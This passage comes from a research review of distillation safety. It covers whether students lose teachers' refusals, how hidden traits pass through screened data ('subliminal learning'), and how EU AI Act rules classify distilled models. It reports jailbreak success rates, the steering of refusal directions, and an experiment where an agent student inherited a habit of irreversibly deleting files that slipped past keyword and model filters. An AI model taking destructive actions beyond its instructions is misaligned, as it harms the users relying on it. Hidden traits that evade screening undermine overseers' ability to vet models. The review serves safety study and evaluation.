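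### Filters and account checks are not in the outputs

Jahan and Sun point out that customers who see only a model's final text can't see its filters, its safety labels or its reasons for refusing. When a filter blocks an answer, someone collecting training data gets either nothing or a stock message, which they probably throw away. The student trains on the answers that got through, which don't show how the filter chose them.

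A teacher's published results can be misleading even for a student that copies the teacher model perfectly, because those results may include the effect of a filter that the student lacks. Suppose the teacher model complies with 20% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% of those answers. A test of the whole product gives a harmful compliance rate of 2%. A student that behaves exactly like the teacher model but has no filter has a rate of 20%, ten times the published rate.

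Even people testing a model can't always tell which protections they are measuring. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini, but the researchers didn't know whether the beta's guardrails would stay in place in the public release. A reviewer would need to know which safeguards were switched on before using such a result to predict anything about a student.

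### Training the student on the teacher's refusals

The obvious remedy is to put refusals into the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that fulfilled only 3.1% of the harmful requests in their test. They collected its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and used them to train three small models that could already follow instructions. They tested these students on 3,150 different harmful prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

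| Student | Attack success rate before (%) | After training on all of o1-mini's responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on a safe model's responses to harmful requests made the students less safe. Repeated runs confirmed that the attack success rate rose for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's increase could be due to chance, although more of its answers became incoherent or irrelevant. The rate also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points in three larger students of 12 to 14 billion parameters.

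The best-supported explanation is that many of o1-mini's responses were not simple refusals. Another model classed only 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which included careful accounts of controversial history and multiple-choice answers comparing safe responses with unsafe ones. These boundary responses are harmless in themselves, but a student trained on them gets many examples of long, engaged answers to harmful-sounding prompts without the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe.

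When the researchers trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. But this set was little more than half the size of the full one, so some of the improvement may have come from less training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest that students magnify the teacher's weaknesses and that narrow training makes them forget what they knew, but they did not test either cause separately. All three students also lost 5 to 8 points on a test of school mathematics, and leaving out the boundary responses recovered little of that loss.

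The change in safety also varied by language. Qwen's attack success rate rose from 8.0% to 14.1% in the languages with the least available training text, and from 2.7% to 4.4% in widely used ones. In Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the distillation data, Qwen wrote more coherently after the training, and more of its output was unsafe. Llama became slightly safer in both languages. A teacher's good results in English are therefore weak evidence that its student is safe in English, and even weaker evidence that the student is safe in Swahili.

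### The DeepSeek-R1 students

Many people downloaded the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but R1 itself had little safe behavior to pass on. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts.

LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) was the first comparison of the students with their starting models, and it appeared within weeks of the students' release. It covers the 8-billion-parameter Llama student and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. LatticeFlow, a Swiss company, tested them with COMPL-AI, a set of 27 benchmarks it built with ETH Zurich and Sofia University's INSAIT institute to turn the EU AI Act's requirements into technical checks. The students were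 worse than the original Llama and Qwen models at resisting goal hijacking, in which someone diverts a model from its assigned task, and at keeping their instructions confidential. They also showed more bias than the originals but produced less toxic text.

ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* reports that the Llama student scored 0.15 out of 1 on the combined test of hijacking and leakage. Llama 2 70B, an older and larger model, scored 0.43.

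*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the largest student alongside its teacher and its starting model. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, so higher is better.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | Llama student, 70 billion | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (harmful requests of many kinds) | 51.6 | 46.0 | 52.9 |
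| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 22.3 | 27.1 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6 | 43.2 | 70.4 |
| Phishing over several turns | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The student scored below its starting model on all four tests, although the gap on cyberattacks is small enough to be chance. The teacher's scores did not accurately predict the student's, since the student was less safe than R1 on AirBench and with the code interpreter but safer on cyberattacks. Within AirBench, the student refused 73% of hateful and toxic requests, compared with 62% for its starting model and 69% for R1. This fits LatticeFlow's finding on toxicity and suggests that some of the teacher's safer behavior did pass to the student.

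When the student gave an unsafe answer, it tended to be more helpful than the starting model's. Zhou and colleagues took the AirBench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers for helpfulness with two automatic graders, and the student scored higher with both. A harmful compliance rate measures how often a model helps with something harmful but not how much it helps, so two models with the same rate can pose different risks if distillation has made one of them more capable.

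Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom compared all six students with Llama and Qwen models in Chinese. In one task, the models answered multiple-choice questions about which content was risky. In another, they responded to risky questions, and the researchers counted the harmful answers.

| Student | Risky content identified, before → after (%) | Harmful answers, before → after (%) |
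|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5 → 54.4 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0 → 66.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2 → 76.5 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6 → 81.9 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7 → 82.1 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4 → 82.6 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

The Chinese results are more mixed than the English ones. Four of the six students became worse at identifying risky content, and all six became worse at identifying discrimination. But four of the six also gave fewer harmful answers than before, and the other two, which had given none, now gave some. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the smaller models, which began with weak safety or little Chinese, learned something about both from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

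The "before" models in this study had all been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek's report lists an instruction-trained model as the starting point only for the 70-billion-parameter student, and plain pre-trained models for the other five. For those five, the comparison does not separate refusals that the student lost from refusals that it never had. The 70-billion-parameter student offers the clearest comparison. It became less safe in the English tests but gave half as many harmful answers in the Chinese one, so whether distillation damaged its safety depends on the language and the kind of test.

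### Passing safety on deliberately

A developer can repeat the safety training after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues did this for R1 and all six students with about 50,000 examples, mixing safety instructions with reasoning traces to preserve the models' reasoning ability. Average scores rose by about 11 points for identifying risky content and about 18 points for refusing risky questions, with no notable loss on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The training examples covered some of the same subjects as the safety test, such as discrimination, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of request.

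Other attempts to restore safety have reduced models' abilities more. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) compares several methods on small reasoning models, including three of the R1 students. One existing method, SafeChain, left harmful response rates of nearly 10% in most cases and cut accuracy on mathematics by about 20%. The paper's own method, SafeReAct, brought harmful responses close to zero on two standard tests. It is based on the idea that reasoning training hides a model's refusals without deleting them, so a developer can restore them with a light adjustment.

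Standard tests can overstate how complete such repairs are. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two retrained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Both responded safely every time when the text stated the harmful aim outright, but less reliably when they had to piece it together from scattered information. The retraining may also have made them refuse more harmless requests.

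Deliberative alignment builds safety into the distillation data. The teacher receives a written safety policy with a request, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. The developer filters out bad answers, removes the policy from the prompt, and trains the student on the remaining reasoning and answers. The student should learn to apply the policy from memory. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tests this with seven teachers, most of them distilled from R1, and six students of similar or smaller size.

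Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts but didn't reliably produce safer students, so choosing the safest teacher doesn't guarantee the safest student. Weak teachers did clearly reduce students' general usefulness. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of it when it learned from the reasoning of the smallest teacher, which had 1.5 billion.

The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. During the unsafe answers, the student's token probabilities and internal activity stayed closer to those of its starting model. The researchers used this to build a safeguard that generates eight answers and returns the one whose internal activity is least like the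 starting model's. It reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. In students given further reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22% to 48%.

Those reductions come from choosing among answers, not from distillation. The developer must generate eight answers for every request and keep a copy of the starting model running for comparison. Scores on two tests of general ability also fell by about 8% and 11%, more than the "minimal" loss reported in the paper. The selection happens outside the student's weights, so, like a filter, it is absent when someone runs the weights alone.

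Guo and colleagues' repair of an attacked model comes closest to passing on a teacher's refusals intact. Their method uses two teachers, the approved original model for harmful prompts and the attacked model for database tasks. The results below are for 700 harmful prompts, with the attack, the repair and the test all using the model's normal chat format.

| Model | Attack success rate of approved original (%) | After the attack | After the repair |
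|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 1.7 | 62.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.3 | 61.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 2.4 | 63.3 | 5.3 |

The repaired models also kept the skill that the attacker had taught them. The method needs the token probabilities of both teachers and a supply of harmful prompts, and it reproduces the original's weaknesses. In a bare format without chat markers, the approved Llama-2 fulfilled 18.6% of harmful requests, and its repaired version fulfilled 20.1%. When the attacker had used the chat format and the repair used the bare one, the repaired version fulfilled 28.3%. All these students started from a modified copy of the approved model and were the same size, so the results don't establish that the method would work for a small student from another family.

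### Which of the teacher's results predict the student's

A teacher's bad safety results are better evidence about its students than its good results are. A teacher that often fulfils harmful requests is unlikely to teach a student to refuse them, and *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students pick up a teacher's mistakes disproportionately, especially when training relies heavily on the teacher. R1's poor results were a fair warning about its students, although they did not accurately indicate how unsafe the students would be. o1-mini's attack success rate of 3.1% would have been a poor forecast for students that had rates between 8% and 22%.

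The student's starting model is usually a better guide to its refusals than the teacher is, but mainly as a best case. In Budathoki's experiments, the change in attack success rate after harmless distillation ranged from a drop of about 1 point to a rise of 35. A reviewer could reasonably assume that a student will refuse no more reliably than its starting model did, unless the developer has added safety training. The teacher's results would not show how much less reliable the student will be.

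The teacher's refusal rate is a reasonable forecast of the student's under conditions like those in Guo's repair: the student starts from the teacher's weights or closely related ones, it trains on the teacher's token probabilities for harmful prompts, and users prompt it in the same format the testers used. A company distilling its own model can arrange most of these conditions, but a company training someone else's model on written answers cannot.

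Teacher results that depended on external safeguards do not predict how a student will behave without them. If the developer puts the same filter in front of the student, the filter's test results are still only partly relevant, because the student may produce harmful answers more often or word them differently. Most of the studies here measured refusals with 50 to a few thousand prompts and an automatic judge. This takes little work compared with the human red teaming in a full safety review, so a developer saves little effort by relying on the teacher's refusal results instead of testing the student.

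## Traits that pass without being visible in the training data

A student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through training data in which the trait never appears. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026. In one experiment, they gave a GPT-4.1 model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the model on those lists. The second copy then named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for a model without that training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

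Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, reports that students in the study also picked up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence. According to a Nature Asia summary, Cloud's team acknowledged that favourite animals are a simplistic trait and that the mechanism is unclear.

### The experiment with number lists

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They gave the teacher its trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. The teacher then continued sequences of numbers 30,000 times, and a filter discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They trained a student, which started as the same model without the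 instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and a control student on numbers from the same model without the trait.

The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and was stronger for politicians than for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Training on number lists from the politician-loving teachers also unintentionally made Qwen less likely to decline to name a favourite politician.

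The results varied widely by animal and by model, though. Students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

Examining the numbers didn't help explain this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from the control lists, but it did barely better than guessing.

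### Why a shared starting point matters

A hypothetical tiny model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its liking for owls equals a, and its number output equals a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1.

A student with the same design now trains only to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the number output equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student then produces the same numbers as the teacher and has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls.

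In a student from another family, the number output might be b − a. That student matches the same numbers with a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, so it learns to dislike owls. In a real network, the starting weights help determine which behaviours change together, so two models with different starting weights can respond to the same data as differently as these two students.

The general argument follows the same steps:

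```
teacher after a small change:     θ_T = θ_0 + ε·Δ
student's first training step:    s ≈ η·ε·JᵀJΔ
overlap with teacher's change:    Δ · s ≈ η·ε·‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0
```

Here θ_0 is the shared starting weights, Δ is the direction in which the teacher's weights changed as it learned the trait, and ε is the size of that change. J describes how the model's outputs on the training data respond to small changes in its weights, and η is the student's learning rate. The student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

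The overlap can't be negative, whatever the training data are about, so the first training step never moves the student away from the teacher. When the starting weights differ, the student has a different J and this guarantee no longer holds. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original proof covers only a small region near the shared starting weights, and doesn't guarantee that the student will keep moving in the same direction over many training steps.

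Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked a small digit classifier with three extra, meaningless outputs throughout its training. They trained a teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on any.

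At a typical training step, the change that improved the student's match with the extra outputs had only a slight positive overlap with the change that would have improved digit recognition, but this overlap accumulated over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

Stanton's student image classifiers agreed with their teachers no more often when both started from the same random weights. These students trained on the task itself, so they could learn it directly and depended less on shared starting weights.

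### Teachers and students from different models

Cloud's results fit this theory. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that data from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If this always held, a developer could avoid the problem by using a teacher from a different model family than the student.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it does not always hold. They worked with small research models, mostly from the Pythia family, whose developers trained several versions that differ in only one or two respects. The table shows how often a student favored its teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did, and the median increase in probability among those students.

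| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect was much weaker in those cases. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

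Sharing a model mattered less in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text. A liking for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and teachers built from the same model as the student had no consistent advantage. The researchers had kept animals out of the text, but the teacher still assigned a probability to "bear" at every position. In a related experiment, transfer fell sharply when they removed animal names from the calculation, which a text filter can't do because the names were never in the text.

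*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through even more limited training data. The student saw only a judge model's scores for the student's own answers, but still acquired the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

Some researchers think the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was moderate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same disappearance in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues transferred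 a preference while training all the weights, but their model was about a fiftieth of that size.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. One student, trained with ChatGPT's system prompt on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 9%. This makes the effect less dependable for an attacker, but a reviewer who tests a student without its usual system prompt could miss the trait almost entirely.

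### Steered teachers and the transfer ratio

Whether a student refuses harmful requests matters more for an approval than a trait such as its favourite animal. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026) measured how much of the drop in a teacher's refusals carries over to students trained only on harmless questions.

The researchers used two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. Subtracting that direction as the model writes, a technique called steering, makes it refuse less, and subtracting more strengthens the effect. Each teacher answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts at several steering strengths, and the researchers trained a separate student from the same model family on each set of answers. They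 trained a control student on the unsteered teacher's answers.

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Steering strength | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
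| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

The transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's deterioration that also appears in the student:

```
ratio = (student of steered teacher − control student) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)
```

For Qwen at the strongest setting, the student's rate was 54 points above the control's and the teacher's was 88 points above its normal rate, a ratio of 0.61. A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed to the student, and a ratio of 1 means that the student got worse by as much as the teacher. The ratio is not very informative when the teacher barely changed. At a steering strength of 0.05, for example, the Qwen teacher and student each got worse by one answer out of 100, so the ratio was 1.00.

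Llama's students stayed safe until the teacher was badly compromised, while Qwen's got worse more steadily. The researchers describe Llama's pattern as a sharp threshold, but they tested no teachers between one that fulfils 45% of harmful requests and one that fulfils 94%, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. At the low end, the difference between the Qwen student's 12% and the control's 6% could also be due to chance.

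Harmless training can weaken refusals on its own, but that can't explain these results, because the control students went through the same training and hardly changed. It is less clear that the trait was invisible in the training data. The answers were normal prose, and the filter removed only repetitive or broken ones, so the steered teacher's answers may have had a noticeably more compliant tone. The study also had no control for steering in a random direction, which might have had a similar effect.

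### An agent that deletes files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a habit of deleting things, which could do real damage in a model that operates a computer. They fine-tuned the teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories and producing reports.

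The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, such as "delete", "remove", "prune" and "trash". On average, about 145 plans remained, with fewer than 1,600 words in total. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on these plans.

The student was given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step like archiving it. Its first substantive action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from training on short plans, which teaches a student to act at once, rather than from the teacher's bias. A control student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also chose a destructive action in 16.4% of trials. A closer control, whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible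 actions instead of deletion, did so in 6.9%.

The difference remained when the tools worked and the student could investigate before acting. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the closer control.

Other tests would not have revealed the problem. The student did about as well as the original model on general knowledge, science and mathematics. When the instructions forbade deletion, students trained this way almost always obeyed. The deletion habit appeared when the instructions left the choice open, as instructions to an agent often do.

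Dang and colleagues also asked a second language model to flag any plan that even hinted at deletion. It flagged one, and after that plan was removed, the average rate of destructive first actions was 41.8%, no lower than before. They don't know how the habit passed. The remaining plans contained milder actions than the closer control's plans, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious. The selection of tasks left by the filter may have conveyed the habit, but the habit also passed in larger models for which the filter kept most of the plans.

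The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three runs of the same procedure produced students with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. With a Qwen student, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students was safer than the original Qwen model. The evidence here for transfer between model families is therefore weak.

### CTGT's test of political refusals

In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT published a case in which a trait didn't pass from teacher to student. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that refuses many politically sensitive questions or answers them in ways favourable to the Chinese government. The student, OpenAI's public-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, trained on the teacher's answers to finance tasks.

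CTGT then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and AI models from four companies judged the answers. Semafor reports that when the researchers asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the distilled model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, wrote in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that the student behaved the same as its American starting model.

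This is one company's study of one pair of models and one kind of task. CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers believe distillation is safe. It hasn't released the adapters, the added weights that turned GPT-OSS-120B into this student, so outsiders can't examine them. CTGT also didn't test prompts that call for ordinary safety refusals.

### Why the results differ

The starting models probably explain most of the difference between CTGT's result and the others. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek come from different companies, and CTGT's student learned from written answers. Tang and colleagues found only weak transfer when those two conditions were combined. In the steering study and the clearest of the deletion experiments, the student started from the same model as the teacher or from one in the same family.

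Whether a trait passes to the student may also depend on how broadly it applies. A preference for deleting things, or a general readiness to comply, can affect how a model approaches almost any task, while DeepSeek's political refusals depend on the subject. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to be destructive only when a certain phrase was present. Its students inherited none of the destructiveness, although the teacher may have learned the habit less thoroughly.

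Whether a trait transfers depends on both the training data and the starting model. Numbers are as unrelated to owls as finance is to Tiananmen Square, yet a preference for owls can pass through numbers between copies of one model. Transfer between different models seems to need more varied data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed from one model to another when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects, whereas CTGT's questions covered only finance.

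CTGT's test changed all of these conditions at once, so it can't show which of them protected the student. Training a DeepSeek-based student on the same finance answers would show how much the different starting model contributed.

### What a reviewer can learn from the data and the teacher

These experiments give little support to the idea that a developer can show a student is safe by screening everything it trained on. The number lists contained nothing objectionable, and the deletion plans passed both a keyword filter and a model instructed to be suspicious.

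A statistical difference between two datasets also doesn't establish that one of them will pass on a trait. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the biased teacher's plans from the original model's by their style. But the control teachers wrote in the same style, and their students rarely destroyed anything when they could investigate first.

Better methods for finding or suppressing hidden traits may be developed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists several attempts to find hidden signals, including one that examines a model's average internal activity over a dataset. It also describes a technique that suppresses a hidden trait when a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry the trait. A developer with a single teacher usually doesn't have such a collection.

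Screening still helps remove harmful content that a student would learn directly, but the student's own behaviour also needs testing. Those tests should include ambiguous situations and the system prompts that customers will use. A developer that retrains the student has to repeat the tests, because the same procedure produced one student that was destructive in 9% of trials and another that was destructive in 60%.

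Subliminal learning also makes a missed fault in the teacher more serious. If a company distils ten students from one model, a fault that reviewers missed in that model could appear in all ten. Reviewers would miss it again if they relied on the teacher's results or repeated the same tests on each student. The danger is greatest when the student starts from the teacher's weights and learns from its token probabilities. Guo's repaired models recovered their refusals under the same conditions, so the conditions that make a teacher's good results more informative about a student also make the student more likely to inherit the teacher's hidden faults.

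Even a fault that the reviewers found could be hard to assess. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed the same preference either at the start or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained with the preference at the end passed on substantially more of the bias to their students. A teacher that shows only a mild fault in testing may therefore affect its students more than its score suggests.

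## How AI laws classify a distilled model

A regulator has to decide how the law classifies a student model before it can assess whether the model is safe enough. The student might count as a later stage of its teacher, a modified version of the model it started from, or a new model. This classification determines which company is responsible for the student and what that company has to do.

In the EU, California and New York, no authority licenses general AI models before release. A developer determines its model's legal class and carries out the duties of that class. The teacher's developer may therefore have many test results and documents but no certificate that a student could inherit.

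### The EU's two classes of general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The most advanced models are classified as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their providers must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

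Both classes depend largely on training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk class. Neither threshold is decisive, because a model's actual abilities can change its classification.

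The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

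It is slightly unclear whether the guidelines have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. In May 2026, the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown also describes the same 10^23 threshold, so its July date is probably an error for 18 July 2025.

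### When a developer distils its own model

The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle", so it defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and whatever the provider then develops from that run, before or after release, is the same model. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), states that the original provider's later development is "never a new model".

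This rule is easy to apply when the student keeps some of the teacher's weights. If a company prunes its own model and then uses distillation to recover the lost performance, both versions come from the same pre-training run, so they count as one model.

The answer is less clear when the student starts from random weights and learns to match the teacher's probabilities during its own large pre-training run. A model's lifecycle begins with such a run, so the student would seem to be a new model. But the Commission also lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a model, so a company could argue that the student is a further development of the teacher.

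The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft published that April, would have settled the matter. Under that draft, a company produced a "distinct model" if it did another large pre-training run, or if it modified its own model using more than a third of the compute needed to put a model in the relevant class. The final version has neither rule. It still seems more natural to treat a student with its own pre-training run as a new model, but a developer can't be certain that this reading is right.

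Even if a student counts as the same model as its teacher, the company cannot rely only on the teacher's earlier review. The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess its risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions, and releasing a cheaper version to millions of new users is presumably a key decision. The company must also keep the documentation up to date, so it would have to cover the student as well as the teacher. Treating the two as one model can also add duties, since a student trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP would then belong to the systemic-risk class along with its teacher.

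### When the student starts from someone else's model

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

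The "original model" here is presumably the one whose weights the company changed, which in distillation may not be the teacher. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, it modified Alibaba's and Meta's models, not R1. The comparison would then be with the compute that Alibaba and Meta had used. An outsider that trains a model from random weights on R1's answers hasn't modified anyone's model and is the provider of a new one.

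Distillation rarely comes near one third. The Commission estimates the training compute of a typical large language model as:

```
C ≈ 6 · P · D     P = number of parameters, D = number of training tokens
```

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters (P), so a modification of the whole model exceeds one third of the original training compute only if it uses more than a third as many tokens. One of the Commission's unnamed examples, a model about the size of DeepSeek's smallest student, has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A company would have to train it on another 6 trillion tokens to reach the criterion. If DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens each (an assumption for this calculation), they totaled 4 billion tokens, or 1/1,500 of those 6 trillion.

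Training on this scale can nevertheless change a model a great deal. It made DeepSeek's smallest student good at competition mathematics and Budathoki's Gemma student much less safe. The law firm DLA Piper makes a similar objection in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The firm has seen institutions fine-tune public-weight models on modest datasets and quickly change what the models could do, using far less than a third of the original compute.

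Under the guidelines, a company that distils into someone else's model could count as the provider even below the one-third compute threshold, because the test is whether the change is significant and the threshold is only an indication. A later European Commission FAQ is narrower, stating that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. A company below that figure would probably be safe from enforcement for now, but a court would not have to accept the FAQ's interpretation.

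The European Commission justified its lenient approach partly by assuming, in its April 2025 draft, that no modification by an outside company was yet changing systemic risk significantly. It proposed fixed compute limits of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models and 3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk models. The final version sets the limit relative to the original model's compute, so that companies aren't penalised for modifying small models. Fixed limits of one third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary models and one third of 10^25 for systemic-risk models apply only if the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure.

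Below the limit, companies can have little responsibility for the student. The original provider's documents describe the model before distillation, and the company that distilled it has no duty to document the change as a model provider. It may still have duties for the product it builds around the student. Above the limit, the company has to document the changes and the new training data, but not the whole model.

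An exception applies if the original model was in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission then presumes that the modified version has the same class of capabilities. The company that passed the one-third limit must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The draft explicitly said that such a company should carry out the risk assessment "anew", using whatever information it could get about the original.

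### Whether the teacher's training compute counts

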